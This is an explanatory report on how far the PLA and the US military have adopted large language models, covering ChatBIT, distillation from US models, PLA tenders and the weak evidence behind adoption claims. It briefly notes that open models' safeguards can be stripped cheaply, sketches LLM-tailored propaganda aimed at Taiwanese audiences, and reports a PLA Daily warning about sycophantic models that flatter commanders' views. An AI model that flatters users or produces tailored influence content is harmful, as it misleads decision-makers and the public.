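# How far the Chinese and US militaries have adopted large language models

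## What counts as adoption, and who is said to be ahead

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and the US military are both bringing large language models into their work. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, summarise, translate, write computer code and carry out multi-step tasks. ChatGPT runs on one, as do the chatbots of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Much of what LLMs do well is routine staff work, which armies have a lot of. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) lists three uses closer to combat: coding for cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers, and tailoring synthetic content for influence operations. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes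 Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the passage.

Observers disagree about which military has gone further, partly because of secrecy and partly because they often mean different things by "adoption". Some count journal articles, some count contracts, and others compare the models themselves without looking at whether soldiers use them.

### Why a military wants a model it can unplug

A trained LLM is a very large file of numbers called weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models over a network. Many Chinese developers publish theirs, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own machines without contacting the developer. Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating how such models spread. Their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee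 (2026), describes how users download the models once, adapt and rename them, and build them into other products, which hides their origin. The committees add that a user can remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Chinese researchers fine-tuned Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to make a military model called ChatBIT. In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. A laboratory might put ten thousand questions about radar to a strong model, save the answers, and train a small model to imitate them. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in which military researchers had done this with outputs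 from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Distillation appeals mostly because the resulting models are small. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) explains that they can run locally, without the vast computing resources that a frontier system needs.

Running models locally matters to any army because questions typed into a commercial chatbot go to a company's servers and reveal what the user is worried about, and because the connection may fail in a war. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, from June 2026, criticizes the Pentagon on the second point, arguing that troops can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so they can't be built into weapons, sensors or field equipment. A US Army project for AI that works when communications are cut, announced in March 2026, was still in early development.

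The PLA's buyers seem to have the same concern. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that most of the PLA requests for AI chips they had read were for machines on the buyer's own premises. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling research that would use DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

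Closed models can also run on sealed networks if the developer agrees to install them. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified US government networks, but its talks with the Pentagon later broke down over the company's limits on their use. The US military therefore has to negotiate to run a leading American model on a sealed network, while a PLA unit can download an open model. These negotiations tend to be reported in the press, but downloads leave no public trace, which is one reason the evidence on the two sides looks so different.

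### From an article to a war

It helps to split adoption into six stages. In a hypothetical case, a naval staff wants a model that reads the night's foreign-language shipping notices and drafts a one-page brief by morning.

| Stage | The naval staff's brief | What an outsider might find |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about a use | An officer publishes an article arguing that an LLM could draft the brief | The article |
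| Research prototype | A military academy fine-tunes a downloaded model and tries it on 500 old notices | A paper or patent with test scores |
| Tender or contract | The staff invites bids for the tool, and a company wins | The request for bids, sometimes the award |
| Delivered system | The company installs the tool on the staff's closed network | Often nothing, unless the company advertises it |
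| Routine use | Duty officers open the tool every morning and work from its brief | User counts, if the military releases them |
| Use in military operations | During a blockade, the brief helps the navy choose which ships to stop | Official statements, leaks, or histories written years later |

Projects fail at each of these steps. The academy's model may fail on notices it has never seen, the tender may attract no decent bid, and the installed tool may go unused because the officers don't trust it. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official interviewed by The Cipher Brief, thinks the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is getting from the prototype to trusted operational use. The steps don't always happen in order, since an officer can start using an LLM by pasting a document into a chatbot, without anyone writing a tender.

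Loose wording hides these differences. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is actively adopting" commercial LLMs, and later that it "is deploying" them. Their evidence is requests for proposal, which belong to the third stage and show what a buyer wanted. Near the end they acknowledge that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about PLA adoption. In one example, a notice from March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a practice ground for network attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The same two phrases appeared in November 2026 in a summary of the House committees' findings, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The summary described the military as "actively using" DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for cyber exercises. If both accounts go back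 to the same notice, as seems likely, a request for bids has been reported as an existing practice without any new evidence that anyone delivered the system.

### What each side shows

The Pentagon publicizes its suppliers, contract values and user counts. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to a workforce of millions, and within weeks it had announced another supplier. Outsiders therefore know a fair amount about US contracts and everyday office use, but much less about what happens on classified networks.

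Outsiders learn about the PLA mainly from what its researchers publish and what its purchasing offices ask for. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, draws on more than 100 articles in 16 PLA-affiliated journals, along with officers' public statements and media reports. These sources are good evidence of what PLA authors think and worry about, but they cannot show what software a brigade has on its computers.

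Tenders are closer to practice. The largest study of them, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers acknowledge that they had no classified documents. They did not count requests by technique, because many were too vague or mixed several techniques, so the study gives no figure for LLMs. The PLA wrote the requests largely to attract companies outside the traditional arms industry, which suggests that work by the established state contractors is under-represented. Most budgets were small and most deadlines short, often three to six months, which the researchers interpret as a sign of experimentation. The findings are hard to check because the requests are no longer online and the study omits references to individual documents due to their sensitivity, though the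 researchers invite readers to contact them.

Almost everyone who supplies this evidence also gains something when it sounds impressive.

- **Officials** want credit for their programmes. When the Pentagon announced that xAI's Grok models would join GenAI.mil, its press release promised personnel "a decisive information advantage". DefenseScoop reported that the platform's first weeks had brought mixed reviews and many questions from users.
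- **Researchers** need publications and grants, and a prototype that beats its rivals on a test of the authors' own design helps with both.
- **Vendors** want the next contract, and secrecy makes their claims about military customers hard to check.
- **Congressional committees** want support for legislation. The House chairmen open their foreword by likening Chinese AI to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove, and they go on to urge wider restrictions.
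- **Think tanks** want policymakers to read them. CSET published McFaul and Bresnick's analysis on 20 April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills on chip exports, the very subject of the piece.

For these reasons, the open record is more likely to overstate adoption than to understate it. That doesn't make the evidence false. Tenders are real documents, and CSET explains its caveats more carefully than most. Secrecy has the opposite effect because it hides some adoption, and outsiders can't tell how much.

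### The United States is well ahead

The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, states this view most bluntly. Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the institute gave the US armed forces a "commanding" lead in AI, mostly because of hardware: the United States has more than 4,000 data centres to China's roughly 400, and export controls keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers.

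The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, supports the hardware part. In its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, released on 18 November, the commission called China's shortfall in computing power considerable and blamed it mainly on US export controls, according to *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. PLA-linked buyers kept looking for Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025 because domestic chips from Huawei and Cambricon did not meet the military's needs.

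It is less clear how much this tells us about military use of LLMs. National counts of data centres cover mostly civilian buildings. Training the best models or serving millions of users at once takes a lot of computing power, but a headquarters needs only a few servers to run a mid-sized open-weight model on a closed network. The PLA laboratory mentioned above asked for sixteen chips.

Sophie Wushuang Yi, a postdoctoral fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Military Times that Chinese academic writing is frank about the country's inability, for now, to close the overall gap in military AI. She said the PLA lacks the operational data that US forces have gathered over decades of fighting abroad, and that its habit of centralised command fits badly with the dispersed decision-making that AI-enabled operations require. Yi was speaking of military AI as a whole, but her point about data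 applies fairly well to LLMs, since a model fine-tuned on few or artificial examples will have learned little about real operations. In the same article, Bresnick said Chinese officials fear what AI might generate because it could contradict Xi Jinping and party ideals, a problem that applies even more directly to models that produce text.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said in May 2026 that the United States leads. He was explaining why Beijing was willing to discuss AI at all, and a negotiator in that position would be very unlikely to say otherwise.

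### The PLA is moving fast

Bresnick also appears on this side, without contradicting himself. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, draws on three years of tenders to argue that the PLA is prototyping AI quickly, cheaply and across every domain of war. The PLA buys existing technology, expects some projects to fail, and learns from them. China's subsidies and tax incentives encourage civilian technology firms to rework their products for defence. Yet the article also credits the US military with "critical advantages in computing power, technical talent, and operational experience", and concludes that China is keeping the gap narrow, which implies that the US is still ahead. Its claim about China's pace could be compatible with the Modern War Institute's claim about relative position, though "narrow" and "commanding" are hard to reconcile.

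Their article, too, covers military AI in general, including robot dogs and anti-satellite weapons. For LLMs the better source is McFaul and Bresnick's analysis, which includes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek. They expect the PLA to gain mainly because China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories rather than the government, so every improvement those laboratories release is available to the PLA at little cost. These CSET publications share authors and draw on the same stream of tenders, so they amount to roughly one source of evidence. However, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, supports them with a separate search. It found dozens of PLA procurement documents within six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models, as well as companies that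 had won contracts.

The Pentagon gave a similar assessment in the December 2025 edition of its annual report on China's military. Officials wrote that Chinese progress on LLMs during 2024 had narrowed the performance gap with the leading US models, and that the state's "military-civil fusion" policy gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate" private-sector advances. That wording does not establish that the PLA has received any working systems.

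The House committees go further and say that the assumption of a safe six-month Chinese lag no longer holds in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. Their example is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer judged that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which the developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is still a lag of about five months, but it means that anyone, including the PLA, can now download for free a capability that the American developer had held back.

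Estes doubts that a gap of this size matters much in either direction. Once models are good enough, he argues, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to operational data and command systems. *The Cipher Brief*'s own article concludes from this that China can put its technology sector to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States "has to pass a bill first". This overstates the contrast, since the same article describes Anthropic's models on classified US networks under a $200 million contract.

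Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan told Military Times that the PLA has overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. That would not show a lead in LLMs, because swarms depend largely on other kinds of software. There is some overlap, since a PLA buyer has requested a command system for unmanned vehicles that would use DeepSeek.

### Public evidence cannot rank the two

Fewer people make it their main point that outsiders can't tell how large the gap is. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, comes closest. He told The Cipher Brief that China operates models it has not released, so outsiders have limited visibility into what they can do, and the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". His remark concerns the models. Military use is even harder to compare, because the public record shows American platforms that already have users, but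 only requests for bids on the Chinese side. A researcher who finds no user counts for the PLA learns very little about how much it uses the models, because the absence may reflect what China chooses to publish.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can already do instead of ranking them against American ones. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better, and policy based on rankings makes policymakers complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. That seems right for someone defending a network. But it doesn't settle the question of adoption, because we can't tell from a model's abilities how many units have installed it or whether their officers use it.

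## What Chinese military researchers have built and written

The best-known Chinese military LLM is ChatBIT, and nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from one seven-page journal article. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT as a model designed for open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material such as news sites, journals and social media. Three of the six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, belong to institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

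### How good ChatBIT was

The researchers complained that existing LLMs hallucinated, or stated invented facts, too often for intelligence analysts to rely on them. To address this, they collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and used them to fine-tune Llama-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. They then put military questions to the resulting model, ChatBIT, and to Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that researchers at several universities, most of them American, had made from a Llama model of the same size.

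ChatBIT scored highest on all four measures used in the paper, by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points on three versions of ROUGE. These scores measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "The frigate carries 32 missiles", a model that answers "The frigate carries 23 missiles" matches four of the five words and gets 80 out of 100 on the simplest version of ROUGE, although it has the number wrong. The correct answer "There are thirty-two of them" gets zero. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, and they barely measure hallucination.

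The comparison also favored ChatBIT, which was trained on military dialogues and tested on military knowledge, while Vicuna was trained on ordinary conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes two of the researchers' examples. When they asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. When they asked about a technical measure of how much a weapon contributes to combat power, ChatBIT gave a detailed answer and Vicuna gave a superficial one. These results are consistent with a real gain in military vocabulary and knowledge, but the researchers chose the examples.

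Pomfret and Pang's Reuters report of 1 November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, dates the article to June 2024, while Cheung dates it to March. June seems more likely, because the journal's record gives only the issue number, 3, which Cheung may have taken for the month. The base model was almost certainly the first Llama. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B. Reuters called it "Llama 2 13B" but said Meta had released it in February 2023, when the first Llama came out. Llama 2 followed in July. Cheung also links the model to Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama. Meta had released two newer generations by June 2024.

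Pomfret and Pang found nothing in the article about whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service, and neither the researchers nor China's Defence Ministry answered their questions. The researchers mention strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions only as uses to explore in future. The public evidence therefore shows ChatBIT only as a research prototype.

### Where the 90% came from

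Some coverage credited ChatBIT with about 90% of the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, but there is no sign that anyone measured this. The figure goes back to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a blog post introducing the Vicuna chatbot. Its developers put 80 questions to Vicuna and its rivals and had GPT-4 score the answers out of ten. Vicuna received 638 points in total, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 was only the judge, and the developers called the test "fun and non-scientific".

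Cheung then wrote that Vicuna had allegedly reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, mistaking the model that had judged Vicuna's answers for the one they were compared with. Pomfret and Pang, who quote Cheung and published on the same day, wrote that ChatBIT had beaten models about 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* gave the 90% as ChatBIT's own score. ChatBIT's lead of two or three points over Vicuna in word overlap on military questions can't be converted into a percentage of GPT-4's performance.

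### Meta's reply

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which bars military and espionage uses. Meta has few ways of enforcing that policy once someone has downloaded the weights. Within days of the Reuters story, the company made an exception to the policy to let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

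Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned whether the Chinese researchers had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, that most models are trained on. Her point is fair about new knowledge, since 100,000 dialogues can't cover all of military affairs. But the huge datasets are used to train the base model, and ChatBIT was built on one that had already been trained. Fine-tuning takes far less. Vicuna's developers, for example, used about 70,000 conversations and spent around $300 on training. Meta also had an interest in making the episode look harmless.

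### Jamming a simulated radar

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 for a task closer to combat, helping to control an aircraft that tries to protect itself by jamming enemy radar. According to Cheung, Llama 2 chooses the broad settings for the jamming, while a second program makes rapid adjustments as the enemy manoeuvres. The second program learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving a numerical reward when they work. Adding Llama 2 raised the rewards by about 25 to 31 percent.

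The designers of a simulation decide what earns a reward, such as one point for every second that the simulated radar loses the aircraft. Under that rule, a 30 percent rise in reward would mean that the program collects more points against that radar, not that 30 percent more aircraft would survive. Real operators change frequencies and tactics in ways the simulator may not include, and a program can learn tricks that work only because of flaws in the simulator. The reward also does not measure whether Llama 2 could run fast enough on board.

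*Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result more cautiously. The researchers simulated a contest in which drones jam each other's signals, and used an LLM to plan the opponent's flight paths. The opponent often earned higher rewards than it did on fixed paths, and the researchers present this as a tougher test for the friendly drones inside the simulator.

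Other prototypes from the same period were designed for training and command. According to Cheung, researchers at the state arms company NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in exercises. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues describe a command system they built, which handles military terminology and passes instructions to crewed and uncrewed platforms. Cheung attributes the work to PLA experts, but the team works at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that, like the PLA, answers to the Central Military Commission.

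### Learning from models they cannot download

Researchers can't download the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but they can distil them. The Reuters review, published at the end of July 2026, covered more than 80 papers and patents and found that military-linked institutions widely used distillation. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases.

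The clearest example involving an LLM comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Programmers rely on one-sentence summaries to understand unfamiliar code, and ChatGPT writes them well. In *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that using it means sending the code to an untrusted third party. They trained smaller models on code summaries written by GPT-3.5, so that the work could stay inside military networks. They found no significant difference between the small models and GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision, according to Cheung (2026) in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

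Reuters reported that the unit had used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. That would be odd, given the unit's own objection. More probably the unit gave GPT-3.5 code that it could safely share and meant the sensitive code for the small models. Reuters called it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, because that force holds the unit numbers beginning with 96. The unit's article shows a sensible design for a closed network, but it isn't evidence that the unit's programmers use the tool.

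Other researchers used American models to prepare training data. A team at Xidian University, working with a People's Armed Police laboratory, collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model, corrected the weak ones by hand, and reported that their own model improved greatly. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku write examples for a program that sorts social media posts. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the researchers presumably got access another way.

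The total of more than 80 also includes models that don't handle language, because distillation works on many kinds of AI. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video when its communications were cut. A team at the Academy of Military Science ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated naval operations. These image models may matter more in a battle than a tool that summarises code, but they are not evidence that the PLA is adopting LLMs.

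Chinese journals often publish research one to two years after it was done, so Cheung treats the papers as showing the minimum of current Chinese capabilities. This is reasonable for the models researchers have access to, since GPT-3.5 was old by 2025. The argument is weaker for deployment, because an article can come at the end of a project as easily as at the start.

### Patents for intelligence work

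ChatBIT belongs to a larger body of work on military intelligence. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, collects PLA articles, patent applications and purchasing records on generative AI, meaning LLMs and other systems that produce text, images or sound. The patent applications propose fairly mundane tools.

| Applicant | Filed | Proposed use | Foreign models mentioned |
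|---|---|---|---|
| Academy of Military Science, War Research Institute | June 2024 | Turning online reports of political and economic events into data for strategic analysis | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Academy of Military Science, Systems Engineering Institute | September 2024 | Summarising open-source intelligence cheaply, with an LLM and smaller models together | GPT-4, Llama, Claude and others |
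| National University of Defense Technology | October 2024 | Processing satellite images in response to a user's request | Llama 2, Code Llama |
| Academy of Military Science, Military Science Information Research Center | December 2024 | Writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Llama, BLOOM |

Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, is also the first inventor on the December application. The invention has a narrower aim than ChatBIT, and an intelligence office could probably use it every day. But a patent applicant only has to describe an invention, so the mention of Claude doesn't prove that anyone used Claude. Haver did not test the technical claims.

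A research academy under NORINCO filed the most ambitious patent in October 2024. The proposed method would fine-tune a military model derived from the Chinese open-weight model ChatGLM on reports from spies, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, technical data on weapons, and open sources. The inventors claim that the model could then help at every step of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. The main difficulty may be getting the data. In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained of a shortage of suitable training text and of the difficulty of using state secrets to train LLMs.

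### Faster command, with a human in charge

PLA writers mostly want LLMs to save commanders time. An April 2023 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, described how ChatGPT might merge large amounts of battlefield intelligence into one situation report. In August 2024, other contributors wrote that LLMs could draft intelligence briefs and predict how a battle would change. They also warned that a model is limited to its training data, so it can't replace fresh intelligence. *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, by Academy of Military Science researchers, says LLMs would mainly help build a picture of the situation and help the commander choose a response. It predicts enormous gains in intelligence capability, but says the same tools could lead to catastrophe.

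DeepSeek made these ideas more practical in 2025 by giving the PLA a strong domestic model to run on domestic chips. According to the Jamestown Foundation, PLA experts wrote about building it into the whole chain from sensors to command. According to one of their papers, training DeepSeek took about 40 percent less energy than training GPT-4-class systems, and according to another, DeepSeek is one-eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or energy use, so both comparisons must be based on guesses.

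The Chinese military's official position is that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for phrases that give a human the final decision or the responsibility for it. The number of articles with such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the rise reflects the growth in the newspaper's AI coverage, from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same years. The share of that coverage containing such phrases rose from about 5 percent to 6 percent.

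Lim finds the message awkward, because Xi Jinping's purges have removed most of the senior officers whose judgement it relies on. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone. Lim suspects that Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he doesn't trust, but the counts can't confirm this. As Lim acknowledges, *PLA Daily* shows what the military is willing to endorse publicly, and officers may privately think otherwise. The counts also cover AI in general and begin years before ChatGPT.

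### Cognitive warfare

PLA authors also write about using LLMs in cognitive warfare, meaning operations to change how an adversary's leaders, troops or public perceive events and make decisions. Cheung cites Academy of Military Science experts who propose generating media content to shape narratives, run influence campaigns and wear down enemy morale. LLMs make it possible to tailor this content to different audiences with little effort. For example, a propaganda office could write one rumour about food shortages in Taiwan and have the model produce separate versions for conscripts' parents, fishing crews and retired soldiers, each in a convincing local voice.

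The idea of automating social media manipulation is older than ChatGPT. RAND researchers traced it through the work of Li Bicheng, a military-affiliated Chinese specialist who had earlier proposed automating much of the labour involved. CNAS (2026) reported that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, had worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. The PLA has also issued tenders for "psychological attack" tools. Neither the articles nor the tenders show whether such content has reached an audience, or whether anyone believed it.

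PLA researchers also worry about being deceived themselves. The researchers at the Academy of Military Science who complained about training text also feared that rivals would plant fake technical documents to mislead Chinese analysts. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned in September 2024 that deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real images and recordings, make online intelligence harder to trust. An LLM that reads thousands of web pages for an analyst would take in such fakes too.

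### Doubts about the models

The Jamestown Foundation found that experts at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones and other small autonomous platforms. The same body of research describes V3, another DeepSeek model, as the compact alternative, but reports that it reasons less deeply and gives unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The size comparison is puzzling because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and both have 671 billion weights, so neither would fit on a small drone. The researchers may have meant cut-down versions. The complaint about targeting suggests that somebody has tried V3 on tactical problems.

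Defence research institutes also report that response times fluctuate, results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, and tests have used too few cases to be statistically convincing. Other analysts worry that the model's reasoning is opaque. If officers can't see why it recommends a strike, they can't check the recommendation properly, and it becomes unclear who is responsible when the recommendation is wrong.

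In June 2026, *PLA Daily* warned about sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" and blamed it partly on training with human feedback, which can reward agreeable answers over true ones. For example, a general who already favours a landing in the north may reveal this in how he words his questions. The model then gives him reasons to land there and plays down the alternatives, and he mistakes its answer for independent confirmation.

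## What the PLA has bought and put to use

A PLA unit can get an LLM fairly easily. It posts a notice on the military's procurement website that names one or more acceptable models and lists the intended tasks. A contractor can then download the weights, adapt them and install the model on servers inside the unit's network without the developer knowing.

IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news report on the House committees' findings, describes an early notice for GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu. The notice dates from October 2024, three months before the R1 model made DeepSeek famous. The buyer wanted to run GLM on a military office network and adapt the models there to local needs.

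### Who does the work

Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools that the Jamestown Foundation traced. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells servers built on Huawei chips and is eligible for classified projects. Private firms are less dominant in military AI as a whole. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 2,857 AI contract awards and found that state-owned groups were still the top suppliers. The PLA spread these awards widely, among 1,560 winners averaging fewer than two each.

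Outsiders easily confuse the contractor with the model's developer. Lokmat Times' *Nine US lawmakers urge War Department to list Chinese tech firms* cites Jamestown for the claim that DeepSeek has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, but in Jamestown's text those are hardware contracts held by 100 Trust. The US State Department went further and told Reuters in October 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. That may be true, but tenders can't show it, because a contractor can install DeepSeek's models without asking DeepSeek.

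### What units ask for

The studies of PLA tenders differ in what they collected, and none gives a full count for LLMs. Among the 2023 and 2024 requests Probasco and colleagues read, one was for an LLM-powered system to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet, and another for a system to spot early signs of disease outbreaks. The researchers used keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to pick out the AI-related notices, and checked some of the model's results by hand. Their definition excluded medical systems, so the study would miss most hospital purchases.

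McFaul and Bresnick extended the work into 2025 and 2026 with LLM-specific examples, and promised a full study of the PLA's LLM purchases. That study doesn't seem to have come out yet, as none of the September 2026 titles on CSET's *Reports* page covers the subject.

Sunny Cheung of Jamestown reviewed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 and found dozens that asked for DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders that year and one for Alibaba's Qwen. Its figures are only a partial check on Jamestown's, because Reuters had an early copy of Jamestown's findings and could not verify all of the tenders.

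Sorted by purpose, the dated and undated examples look like this:

| Purpose | Date | What the buyer wanted | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | October 2024 | GLM on a military office network | IANS |
| Translation and analysis | August 2025 | DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, draft documents, and analyse flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Medical records | 2 July, probably 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally, to help write and check records and assist clinical decisions | IANS |
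| Software and AI agents | May, probably 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network without internet access | IANS |
| Command | January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system", supporting development with Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| Drone control | Not given | A DeepSeek-enabled command system for a group of unmanned vehicles | McFaul and Bresnick |
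| Cyber range | March 2025, and 10 July of an unstated year | DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | McFaul and Bresnick; IANS |
| "Psychological attack" | Not given | A DeepSeek model for use with psychological and propaganda systems | McFaul and Bresnick |

Many of these requests are for work any large office might want done. The drone, cyber and psychological systems come closest to combat, but their public descriptions give the least detail about what the LLM would do. In the drone system, for example, DeepSeek might choose routes for the whole group, or it might only turn an officer's typed order into commands for other software, which would require far less trust in the model.

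The later notices suggest that buyers have become less committed to DeepSeek. The May request covered models from four companies, and the hospital buyer would accept either of two. The House committees chose which notices to describe, so this is weak evidence of a trend. But if PLA units treat Chinese models as interchangeable, sanctions on one developer would have little effect.

### One cyber range or two

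The cyber range in CSET's notice from Anhui Province closely resembles the one in the House committees' report, down to the two quoted phrases. But CSET's notice dates from March 2025, while IANS dates the committees' notice to 10 July, without giving a year or province. Unless one of these dates is wrong, there are at least two notices.

There may still be only one project. PLA buyers can publish a statement of intent before they invite bids, and Probasco and colleagues collected both kinds of document, so a single purchase can have several dates. A buyer whose first tender failed might also post it again. But units seem to copy each other's specifications, since the CSET researchers found requests for base security systems "strikingly similar to one another". If the July notice is from 2025, four months after the first, one project seems more likely. If it is from 2026, a second range is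 about as plausible as a single one. Counting one range is safest until someone publishes both documents.

Neither date is evidence that the range has become a working weapon. According to IANS, the committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

### A few dozen notices among millions

The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day for goods of every kind, or roughly 4.5 million over six months. If the "dozens" of notices in which Jamestown found the PLA asking for DeepSeek number about sixty, they make up about one in 75,000.

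Most of the purchases in that comparison are things like food and building repairs, so AI purchases are a better yardstick. CSET found more than 9,000 AI-related requests over two years, or about 2,250 every six months on average, and sixty would be nearly 3 percent of that. This figure is still rough, because CSET's requests come from earlier years and include drones and virtual reality equipment.

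Both percentages are shares of notices, and a small share doesn't mean that few people use the models. For example, a theatre command, one of the PLA's regional headquarters, could buy one server with DeepSeek on it, let 5,000 staff log in, and post only one notice for the purchase. The same command might post 200 notices for vegetables that year. A unit that already has suitable servers can download a model without buying anything, and a classified purchase won't appear on the public site.

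The notices can also overstate use. One purchase may produce several documents, a tender may attract no acceptable bid, and a contractor may add DeepSeek to an existing product because buyers recognise the name. Jamestown told Reuters that DeepSeek notices became more frequent during 2025. The increase is some evidence of demand, but the number was almost bound to rise because the model became famous only in January of that year.

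### Signs of actual use

Some of the best evidence that the PLA uses LLMs comes from its hospitals. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command had installed a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights to suggest treatment plans to doctors. Other military hospitals were doing similar things. The July notice seeking help with medical records also points to medical use. Part of the PLA has therefore adopted LLMs, but its medical use of them is little guide to how a brigade would fight.

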